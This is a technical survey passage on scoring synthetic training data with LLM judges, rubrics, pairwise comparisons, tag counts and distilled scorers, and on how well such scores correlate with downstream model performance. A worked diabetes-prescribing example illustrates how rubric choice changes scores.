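# Using language models to score synthetic training data, and how well the scores predict downstream performance

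## What is being scored, and what it would mean for a score to predict performance

Synthetic data are training samples that a generative model has written, wholly or in part, such as exam questions with worked answers, invented medical notes, conversations and computer code. Developers use them where real data are scarce, private or expensive to label. Because a language model writes samples cheaply, developers often have several candidate datasets, made with different prompts or generators, and have to choose among them or cut each one down. A common method is to have a second language model rate every sample for correctness, difficulty, educational value or some other property, and to keep whatever scores highly. This relies on the assumption that data with higher ratings train better models.

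Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, give a formula for the ideal way to choose among K candidate datasets, which is to train a model on each, measure each model's performance on real, labelled examples, and take the dataset that produced the best result. They consider this infeasible. It requires K training runs and labelled real data, and the lack of such data is often why the developer wanted synthetic samples. For datasets that teach step-by-step reasoning, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, describe the usual procedure as trial and error through expensive fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset).

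Developers would instead like an intrinsic metric, a number computed from the data alone that is higher for datasets that will be useful. Usefulness here means downstream performance, the test result of a model trained on the data. The model trained to measure this is called the student model.

An alternative to any such metric is to train a small model on each dataset and compare the results. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of many sizes from scratch on 25 text corpora. Ranking the corpora by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus for a one-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Training length increased in proportion to model size, so a small run used roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. The corpora were mostly web text, so the 80% figure may not hold for synthetic fine-tuning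 sets. Still, a metric that picks the better dataset in 60% of pairs is more accurate than chance but quite possibly less accurate than a small training run.

### From attributes to a dataset score

Discussions of data filtering easily shift between different meanings of "quality". *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) finds no agreed definition. Most authors mean correctness or cleanness, some count diversity as part of quality, and others treat diversity separately. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean the usefulness of a dataset for training. If quality means usefulness, higher-quality data train better models by definition, and the only open question is whether a rating measures quality. If quality means correctness, a competent reader can check it by reading the data, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it helps a student model.

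Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, offer definitions that avoid the slide. An attribute is a function T that assigns to each sample a number between 0 and 1. The value is 1 if the sample has the property, 0 if it lacks it, and something in between if it has the property to some degree. A quality score for a sample ω combines k attributes through some function f:

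Q(ω) = f(T₁(ω), …, Tₖ(ω))

The score of a dataset is then the mean of Q over its samples.

Suppose a rater gives a physics problem 4 out of 5 for correctness, 2 for difficulty and 5 for clarity. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns these marks into 0.75, 0.25 and 1. If f is the average, the problem scores 0.67 and probably passes a filter. If f is the minimum, it scores 0.25 and probably does not. The definition does not favour any particular f, and a developer who reports only "the quality score" has chosen one without saying which.

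Averaging scores over samples also discards information. A dataset in which half the samples score 0 and half score 1 has the same mean as one in which every sample scores 0.5. Ten thousand copies of one excellent problem score as high as ten thousand different excellent problems. Havrilla and colleagues therefore treat diversity, meaning a dataset's coverage and lack of self-similarity, as a property of the whole set. Alongside quality and diversity, they add a third characteristic, complexity, which is roughly the difficulty of a sample or the number of parts a solver has to put together.

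For years, human annotators supplied the attribute values. A large language model (LLM) can do the same job. This LLM judge receives a prompt containing the sample and a rubric, the written criteria that define each mark, and outputs a mark. Judging millions of samples with a large model is still expensive, so developers often train a small model, called a distilled scorer, to imitate the judge's ratings and run it on the full dataset. For example, the FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from Llama 3's ratings of the educational value of web pages.

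### The rival measures

Some alternatives to LLM judges need less computation, and some are much older. Rule-based measures apply a fixed formula to the text. The simplest is average length, counted in words or in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The type-token ratio measures vocabulary variety by dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as texts get longer because common words recur. The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) corrects for this by averaging how many consecutive words it takes for the ratio to drop below a set level.

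N-gram measures work on runs of n words. "The patient reports pain" and "the patient reports fever" together contain six two-word runs, four of them distinct, so their distinct-2 value is 4/6, or 0.67. Self-BLEU measures how much each sample's n-grams overlap with those of the others, and a high value indicates a repetitive dataset. These measures compare only wording. "The patient reports pain" and "she says it hurts" share no words, though a doctor would learn much the same from either. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, make this criticism in general terms and use vectors instead.

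An embedding-based measure passes each sample through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The similarity of two samples is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity over all pairs of samples shows how repetitive a dataset is. If two of three samples are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, the average is 0.37.

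Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a different summary of the same similarities. They arrange the similarities of n samples in an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n, and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is an effective number of different samples. It equals 1 if all n samples are identical and n if no two have anything in common. With three samples, two identical and the third completely different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. Its advantage over average similarity is clearer in larger datasets. If a dataset consists of m equally common and completely different kinds of sample, its average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Going from 50 kinds to 100 raises the average dissimilarity only from 0.98 to 0.99, but doubles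 the Vendi score from 50 to 100.

Su and colleagues divide diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how evenly the samples fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). They collect 21 embedding-based measures that respond to these components differently. Names for the measures are inconsistent, and "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. Chen and Zhong use mean distance to medoids, which groups the samples into clusters and averages each sample's distance from the most central member of its cluster. None of these measures depends on the quality of the samples, so random strings of words would look highly diverse. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their diversity score with a measure of quality.

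Other embedding-based measures compare the synthetic samples with a reference set, a sample of real data or of data from the target domain. The most important for what follows is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, for instance whether tissue measurements from two laboratories can be pooled. The idea is to search a class of smooth functions for the one whose average value differs most between the two samples; MMD is that largest difference. For suitable classes the search has an exact solution that needs only pairwise similarities:

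MMD² = (mean similarity within the synthetic set) + (mean similarity within the reference set) − 2 × (mean similarity between the sets)

The similarity here usually comes from a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ controls how quickly it falls. If the mean similarity is 0.7 within a repetitive synthetic set, 0.5 within the reference set and 0.4 between them, then MMD² is 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the similarity between the sets rises to 0.55, MMD² falls to 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD² reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

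Domain adaptation theory, which studies models trained on one kind of data and tested on another, gives a reason to expect MMD to predict downstream performance. Both Liang and colleagues and Chen and Zhong appeal to it. Its results bound the error on the target data by the error on the training data plus the discrepancy between the two kinds of data, plus further terms. A small MMD therefore lowers the upper bound on the error but does not determine how far below that bound the error will be, and Liang and colleagues state that the theorem does not prove gains for language models. Chen and Zhong also compute MMD on the inputs without the labels, so a set of realistic questions would get the same score whether its answers were right or wrong.

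MAUVE, by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), also compares machine text with human text. It embeds both, groups the vectors into clusters, and calculates the share of each text in each cluster. Suppose human medical notes divide 40/30/30 among heart disease, surgery and psychiatry, and synthetic notes divide 80/20/0. Synthetic notes can go wrong by including text that people would rarely write, or by omitting text that people do write, such as the psychiatry notes here. The standard measure of such gaps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can become infinite when a share is zero. MAUVE therefore compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, varies the proportions of the mixture, and takes the area under the resulting curve. The score lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the distributions match.

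Proxy-A-Distance serves the same purpose, using a classifier trained to tell synthetic samples from real ones. It equals 1 − 2E, where E is the classifier's error rate. A classifier that does no better than chance (E = 0.5) gives a distance of 0, and one that is wrong on 10% of samples gives 0.8.

Model-based measures are numbers computed with a trained model. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model assigns each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Some developers discard high-perplexity text as noise, while others seek it out as difficult material from which a model can learn more. Havrilla and colleagues list perplexity under both quality and complexity. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of responses of which annotators preferred one. It outputs a single number per response, so an answer that gets 2.1 ranks above one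 that gets −0.3. The number isn't tied to a named attribute, so a reader cannot tell whether the first answer ranked higher for being correct, polite or long.

### The claims to test

Havrilla and colleagues judge all these measures by how widely they apply, what resources they require and how closely they track downstream performance. They argue that general measures such as n-gram overlap and embedding similarity need no domain knowledge, so they apply widely but often miss features that matter in a particular domain, such as the skill that a programming puzzle exercises. An encoder may produce similar embeddings for two puzzles about a railway timetable, even though one requires sorting a list and the other requires searching a graph.

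An attribute measure can capture that difference if someone who knows programming has first decided that skills matter and listed them. Attribute measures therefore have to be designed anew for each domain. They were also expensive when humans did the labelling. According to the survey, LLM judges have made the labelling affordable but do worse on complex tasks and attributes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern in *LLMs-as-Judges* about domains where the judging model lacks the relevant knowledge.

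If Havrilla and colleagues are right, attribute ratings should predict downstream performance better than general measures do, especially in specialised fields, and judges should agree less with experts as attributes get more complex. The survey relies on a single comparison on instruction-following data, in which measures that used GPT-4 as a judge beat purely lexical ones. The claim about complex attributes is the most likely to be out of date, since it dates from December 2024 and is based on models that newer ones have long surpassed.

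The survey also claims that quality mostly improves performance on test data that resemble the training data, diversity mostly improves performance on data that do not, and complexity helps with both up to a point, then does harm. Quality and diversity also tend to trade off, because strict filtering removes unusual samples along with bad ones. A rating could therefore predict one test result well and another badly for the same datasets.

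### What a correlation can show

When researchers say that a score predicts performance, they usually mean that the two are correlated across datasets. For example, a judge might rate five datasets from 1 to 5, and a researcher might train one student model on each.

| Dataset | Mean score | Accuracy (%) | Score minus average | Accuracy minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 41 | −0.56 | −3.6 | 2.016 |
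| B | 3.4 | 46 | −0.26 | 1.4 | −0.364 |
| C | 3.6 | 44 | −0.06 | −0.6 | 0.036 |
| D | 4.0 | 47 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 0.816 |
| E | 4.2 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.216 |

The products add up to 2.72. The squared deviations add up to 0.792 for the scores and 21.2 for the accuracies, and the square root of 0.792 × 21.2 is 4.10. The Pearson correlation is 2.72 / 4.10, or about 0.66. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

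The Spearman correlation uses only the datasets' ranks. The datasets rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by score and 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 by accuracy, where 1 is the lowest. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (5 × 24) = 0.5. Liang and colleagues prefer Pearson because they think a useful metric should reflect both which dataset is better and by how much. Spearman is less sensitive to one extreme dataset.

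Despite a correlation of 0.66, the score picks the better dataset in only seven of the ten possible pairs. A developer who relied on it would choose dataset E, which produced the third-best model. The correlation also depends mostly on dataset A. Without it, the Pearson correlation for the remaining four is 0.14. A judge that can identify one plainly bad dataset but can't tell the rest apart will produce similar numbers.

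Chance could also produce these correlations. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if score and accuracy were unrelated, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For Pearson, the test in a University of Sheffield statistics workbook compares r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), where n is the number of datasets here, with the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The result is 1.54, which corresponds to p of about 0.22. For Spearman, 27 of the 120 possible orders of five accuracies would agree with the scores at least this well. Including equally strong disagreement gives p of about 0.45, so neither correlation is significant.

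The threshold depends heavily on the number of datasets, as UConn's *r Critical Value Table* shows.

| Number of datasets | Pearson correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.40 |

Training a student on each dataset takes a lot of compute, so most studies use few datasets and fall near the top of this table. Liang and colleagues, for example, have between 8 and 14 datasets per domain. A correlation of 0.6 is significant with 14 datasets but not with 8, and failing to reach significance with 8 is poor evidence that a metric is useless. Barely reaching significance is also weak evidence that a metric is useful. With 8 datasets and a correlation of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94. A researcher who tries twenty worthless metrics on the same datasets should expect one of them, on average, to reach significance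 by chance.

Accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora. In the example, the accuracies for datasets B to E are within three points of one another, so training again might well change their order.

Even a strong correlation across many datasets does not show why it holds. Su and colleagues warn that a diversity measure may track performance through something other than diversity. Ratings have the same problem, since highly rated datasets may also contain longer answers or come from a stronger generator. Researchers use three kinds of study, which answer different questions. In an accuracy study, they compare a judge's ratings with experts' ratings or known answers. This shows whether the judge measures the intended attribute, but nothing about training. In a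 correlation study, they compare whole datasets, as in the example above. In a training experiment, they train one student on the highest-rated samples from a pool and another on equally many samples drawn at random from the same pool. Any consistent difference between the students then comes from the selection, but it comes from the rated attribute only if the two sets of samples are alike in length, topic and anything else that might raise a test score.

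## How a language model is prompted to score an attribute

Suppose a language model has written two samples for a medical training set, both containing the same question about a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 24, who needs a first drug. (The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and is usually above 90 in healthy young adults.) The first answer recommends metformin, gives a starting dose and a schedule for raising it, explains how the drug lowers blood sugar, and advises a blood test after three months. Prescribing rules exclude metformin for this patient because his eGFR is below 30. The kidneys remove the drug from the body, and a build-up can make the blood dangerously acidic. Nearly all of the answer would still be good advice for most patients.

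The second answer is a single line recommending linagliptin, 5 mg once a day, with no dose change for kidney function. It is safe and reasonable but explains very little. A rating of clinical correctness should put the second answer above the first.

### Rating on a scale

The most direct method is to have the judge score one sample at a time against a rubric, often on a scale of 1 to 5. Here are a generic rubric and a clinical one.

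| Mark | Generic rubric | Clinical rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not answer the question, or makes no sense | Recommends something that the patient's kidney function, allergies, pregnancy or other drugs rule out |
| 2 | Answers part of the question and is hard to follow | Safe, but the wrong treatment for the condition |
| 3 | Answers the question with little explanation | Reasonable treatment, but the dose is wrong or missing |
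| 4 | Answers clearly with some explanation | Reasonable treatment and correct dose, but no plan for monitoring |
| 5 | Answers fully and clearly, with reasons and practical detail | Reasonable treatment, correct dose and a plan for monitoring, all justified from this patient's details |

The metformin answer scores 5 under the generic rubric and 1 under the clinical one, while the linagliptin answer scores 3 and 4 respectively. A developer who keeps samples that score 4 or more would therefore train on the dangerous metformin answer if they used the generic rubric, and on the safe linagliptin answer if they used the clinical one. A capable judge might lower the metformin answer's score under the generic rubric too, because the judge's training data probably included the prescribing rules, but that rubric doesn't require the check.

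Developers word their rubrics in several ways. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used an additive prompt, in which the judge, Llama 3 70B, starts from zero and adds a point for each of five statements that is true of the page. The judge then justifies the total in up to 100 words before stating it. The developers found that this format worked best of the several they tried. The five statements describe successive levels of one attribute, from containing some basic information to being outstanding teaching material. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) instead awards each point for a separate criterion, such as relevance, coherence or readability, so a reader can't tell from a total of 3 which criteria the text met.

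Direct rating is still widely used. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) rates Hindi text from 1 to 5 and describes each mark in words, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds only the language to the original FineWeb-Edu prompt. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which rates models' responses rather than training data, uses four labels worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Its rubrics contain a short, ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches decides the label. This layout would suit the medical case because the first rule could give a 0 to any drug that the patient's details exclude, however good the explanation.

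The choice of scale affects the result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale changed the converted score by more than 10 points for 4.8% of answers to mathematics problems and for 20% of answers in an instruction-following test. Rounding can't fully explain these changes, because it could produce a gap of at most 10 points. Variation between runs may also contribute, since scores on one unusual scale (0.74 to 1.48) differed from those on the 0–5 scale for 28.8% of answers to one benchmark in one experiment and for 13.8% in another. Even so, it is not safe to treat a cut-off of 4 out of 5 as equivalent to 8 out of 10.

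The order in which the rubric lists the marks also affects the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged five-point rubrics so that each mark appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the mark in the last position 31% of the time and the one in the first position 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Averaging over several random orders helps the more biased judges, and three orders give roughly two-thirds of the improvement that ten do, but they require three judge calls per sample instead of one.

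Five-point scores are coarse, and judges often use only part of the scale. In an extreme case from *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Llama 3 8B gave 80% of one system's answers a 4. A developer who wants the best tenth of such a dataset has to choose among examples with the same score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared five-point scores with the same judge's choices between pairs of answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods conflicted on 23% of pairs, including pairs that only one method scored as a tie.

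One remedy uses the probabilities behind the mark. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each number on the scale, and a developer can take the weighted mean instead of the likeliest mark:

score = Σ p(y) · y

Suppose the judge, using the generic rubric, gives the metformin answer a 5 with probability 0.55, a 4 with 0.30 and a 3 with 0.15. The most likely score is 5, but the mean weighted by probability is 4.4. Another answer with 0.95 on 5 and 0.05 on 4 has a mean of 4.95, so the mean separates two answers that would tie on their most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean agreed with human preferences more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35%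 for Llama-3.1-8B. Widening the scale to 99 points reduced the ties for Llama but not for GPT-4o. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the weighted mean.

The method works less well when the judge reasons before it gives a mark. Written reasoning tends to commit the model to one verdict, which concentrates the probabilities on one number. In the experiments of Wang, Zhang and Choi, a brief explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's marks from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of length 1. A developer can instead run the judge several times and average the marks, which costs proportionally more.

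Developers also discard detail after the rating. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) has the judge rate rarity, complexity and informativeness from 1 to 10, along with an overall score, because a smaller scale missed subtle differences. It then converts the overall score to a scale of 0 to 5. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) gives the conversion, which merges scores only at the ends of the scale: 1 to 4 all become 0, 5 to 8 become 1 to 4 respectively, and 9 and 10 both become 5.

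A filter that uses a very short scale can't make fine distinctions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers had earlier versions of Llama 3 score code samples 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and kept only samples with a total score of 2. Benchmark results initially fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. The developers then revised some of the hardest samples until those samples passed the filter.

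### Who supplies the criteria

Writing the clinical rubric required knowing that kidney function limits the choice of drug. A domain expert can supply such knowledge, but turning it into instructions takes work. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) spent about two weeks on the rubric for general documents in *propella-1*, revising definitions after each round of trial annotation. The finished rubric has about 8,000 words and covers 18 properties, with examples and rules for borderline cases.

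Experts can also write a checklist in place of a scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, requires items to be clear, measurable, independent of one another and limited to one aspect each. "Correct drug and dose" would fail the last condition. *LifeSearch* (2026), which rates research reports written by models, has human annotators give each item r a weight w, and the judge records a pass (y = 1) or a fail (y = 0):

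score = Σ wᵣyᵣ / Σ wᵣ

The medical sample could be scored on five items: whether the answer names a drug, gives a dose, explains the choice, plans a follow-up test, and avoids recommending anything the patient's details rule out. The metformin answer passes only the first four. With equal weights, it scores 4/5, or 0.8. If a doctor judges the last item, safety, to be more important and gives it a weight of 4 and the others 1 each, the answer scores 4/8, or 0.5.

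A simpler option is to let the judge choose the criteria. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts on eight collections of human-rated texts. The first prompt contained only a request for an overall quality score, the second added the name of a criterion, such as coherence, and the third added a definition and a description of each score. GPT-4-Turbo's correlations with human scores were 0.414, 0.468 and 0.469, so the full rubric was barely better than the criterion's name alone. The full rubric helped the small Llama 3 8B more, raising its correlation from 0.294 to 0.352.

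Most of these texts were summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems. The result may not hold for medicine, because judging whether an answer is "clinically safe for this patient" requires dozens of separate checks, whereas "coherent" means much the same to most readers. A developer can have the judge model list the checks first, but if it leaves out kidney function, it may well overlook kidney function when it rates the answer.

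Real data can be a third source of criteria. Chen and Zhong have a model compare real samples with synthetic ones and write the differences into a rubric. For example, real clinic notes would show doctors avoiding metformin for patients with a low eGFR, provided the sample included such patients. Synthetic notes score higher on this rubric when they resemble the real ones, so repeating mistakes that doctors commonly make would also raise the score.

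A small set of human scores can help to choose between prompts. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to select the judge, the prompt and the prompt's language. The developers scored 50 by hand. The other 50 were translated pages from FineWeb-Edu that kept the scores from that dataset's English scoring model, so half of the test measured agreement with another model.

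### Asking a yes/no question

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, dropped the scale altogether. Their evaluator, UniEval, answers a yes/no question about each attribute, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum excludes the remaining 0.2, which is the probability that the model begins its reply with another word.

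Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval specifically for this task, starting from T5, a type of language model that predates today's chat systems. They used good texts as positive examples and made negative ones by fixed rules, such as changing numbers or replacing words with their opposites. Later researchers applied the same idea to general models using only a prompt. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) has a model answer whether a sample belongs in the training set for a given task, and uses the probability of "yes" among all tokens as the score. In the example above, this method would give 0.6 instead of 0.75.

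The wording of the question matters as much as a rubric. For the metformin answer, a judge asked "Is this a correct answer?" might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, for a score of 0.75. Asked "Is this drug safe at the patient's eGFR?", it might give "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.8, for a score of 0.11. Each attribute needs its own question and call, but this is usually still the cheapest way to use a large model because the judge outputs only one token per call.

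The result is a continuous number with few ties, but it measures the model's confidence in a yes, so a passable answer and an excellent one may both score 0.99 for helpfulness. The ratio also doesn't show when the model is likely to ignore the format. Probabilities of 0.06 for yes and 0.02 for no also give 0.75, although 92% of the probability is on other tokens. The method requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold or return only for the few most likely tokens. *ReGround* (2026), which uses the ratio to rank passages by relevance, has a fallback for when one of the two probabilities is missing, and retries calls that produce neither answer.

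### Comparing texts in pairs

Readers often find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to score either one. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested in *QuRating* whether this also holds for a language model. They ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5-turbo either rate each one from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 pairs. Agreement with their ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), was 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the ratings, or roughly 40 correct pairs against 36. Ten documents and one old model are weak evidence for a general rule. Wang, Zhang and Choi later found that GPT-4o judged better when comparing two texts, while smaller models often did better when rating one at a time.

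To turn choices into scores, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each text a rating s such that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal ratings give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position, and generated several replies for each order. Suppose the criterion is patient safety, and the judge picks the linagliptin answer over the metformin answer in 8 of 10 replies in one order and 10 of 10 in the other. Averaged over both orders, its confidence is 0.9, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

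A third answer might only advise the patient to see a doctor. If the judge prefers linagliptin to this evasive answer with a confidence of 0.8, linagliptin's rating is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. The ratings are then 0 for metformin, 0.81 for the evasive answer and 2.2 for linagliptin, and the formula predicts that the evasive answer beats metformin with a probability of 0.69. If the judge's confidence that it does is actually 0.5, no set of ratings can reproduce all three confidences, and the fitting procedure finds the ratings that fit them best.

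Wang, Song and colleagues found such conflicts, either circular preferences or contradictory ties, in about 15% of the small groups of answers they tested with Llama-3.1-70B. Giving each text a single rating hides these contradictions. The ratings are also purely relative. Adding 10 to each of them changes none of the predictions, and one answer would still be rated highest even if every answer in the dataset were dangerous.

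Comparing every pair is impractical for a large dataset, since a million texts form about 500 billion pairs. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo judge 250,000 pairs on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise. The pairs came from 500,000 documents, so a typical document appeared in only about one comparison, far too few to rate it separately. They therefore trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to rate each text so that the ratings were consistent with GPT-3.5-turbo's choices. The model correctly predicted over 93% of held-out choices.

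*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes another way to limit the number of comparisons. Baichuan's developers compared each prompt with 30 fixed anchor samples from the same category and combined the results into one quality label. Each prompt needs only 30 comparisons regardless of the dataset's size, but all prompts that beat every anchor receive the same top label.

Pairwise judging remains common for ranking chat models' answers, but in 2025 and 2026 developers have often returned to single ratings for training text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives a reason that also applies to training text: some uses, such as grading against a rubric, need an absolute judgement, and a comparison provides only a relative one.

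### Counting tags

*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) prompts ChatGPT to tag each instruction instead of scoring it. ChatGPT writes short tags for the instruction's intentions and topics, without a fixed list to pick from, and explains each tag. The paper measures an instruction's complexity by its number of tags, a dataset's complexity by the average number of tags per instruction, and a dataset's diversity by the share of all known tags that appear in it.

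Letting the model word the tags freely produced over 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of one another. Lu and colleagues first dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardising capital letters, punctuation and word endings reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar embeddings left 6,587. Finally, they combined tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". In a pool of 306,044 samples from four datasets, each sample had 4.48 tags on average.

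The medical question might receive three tags: drug choice, type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. If the user also asked for a table and a French translation, it would have five, although the clinical problem would be no harder. The metformin and linagliptin samples have the same count because the tags describe only the question, so the count doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Counts are also whole numbers, and many samples tie. Lu and colleagues caution that small differences mean little, because ChatGPT can miss tags and the clean-up removes others.

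Meta's developers used these tag counts for Llama 3, together with a three-point rating of difficulty. More recent projects tend to have the model choose from fixed lists, which makes most of the clean-up unnecessary. Idahl and colleagues, for example, use 18 properties, including content type (18 options), business sector (37 options), and five-level ratings of reasoning depth and educational value. A developer can then select documents with deep reasoning and little advertising, which would not be possible with only one overall score. But a fixed list omits anything its designers did not foresee, and general lists like these have no entry for a drug that the patient cannot safely take.

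### Training a small scorer

The full instructions from Idahl and colleagues are about 14,000 tokens long, so rating a million documents one at a time would require processing 14 billion tokens of instructions alone. A distilled scorer avoids most of this processing because the large judge then rates only a sample of the data.

In FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The developers then fitted a linear model to predict the score from an existing encoder's vector for each page, using 410,000 pages for fitting and 50,000 for checking. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages with at least 3, so the effective threshold was about 2.5.

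The scorer's F1 on the held-out pages was 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of the pages it kept that Llama 3 had marked 3 or higher, and recall, the share of the pages Llama 3 had marked 3 or higher that it kept. F1 here measures agreement with Llama 3, so a scorer that reproduced all of Llama 3's marks, including the mistaken ones, would reach 100%.

Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 400 per trillion. The larger QuRating scorer needed 520 GPU-hours for 260 billion tokens, or about 2,000 per trillion. Idahl and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model labels a million documents for all 18 properties in 10.3 hours on one H100.

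Idahl and colleagues describe this combination of a large judge and a small scorer as the dominant form of model-based filtering since 2024, and developers have kept extending it. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 German documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained one scorer for each attribute. *LASER* (2025) trained a separate scorer for instruction difficulty, using an 8-billion-parameter language model with a numerical output instead of a small encoder.

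A small scorer can miss distinctions that the judge made. If the patient's eGFR were 90 instead of 24, the metformin answer would be sound. The two versions differ by one number, so an encoder probably gives them similar vectors and a linear formula gives them similar scores, even if the judge scored one 5 and the other 1.

A single score loses more information when the text is long. The FineWeb-Edu scorer accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) splits each sample into chunks, averages their scores, and averages again over groups of samples. A hospital record with three chunks scored 5 and one dangerous chunk scored 1 would average 4 and pass the filter.

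The scorer may also learn a style that tends to accompany high marks. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages rose above the threshold of 3. The Llama judge is also a source of error, because human annotators who applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric to 100 pages gave marks 0.77 points lower on average than the judge did. The researchers had picked these pages because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

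## Whether the scores are accurate, and what domain knowledge they need

Developers normally check a judge's scores against better scores from experts, or against data with known errors, but both are expensive at the scale of a training set. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* proposes a method, DS2, that uses neither. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B rate the same 300,000 or so instruction samples, half of which came from datasets written by language models. Although all three judges used the same prompt, Llama and Mistral gave a large share of the samples 3 out of 5, while GPT-4o-mini's scores varied more.

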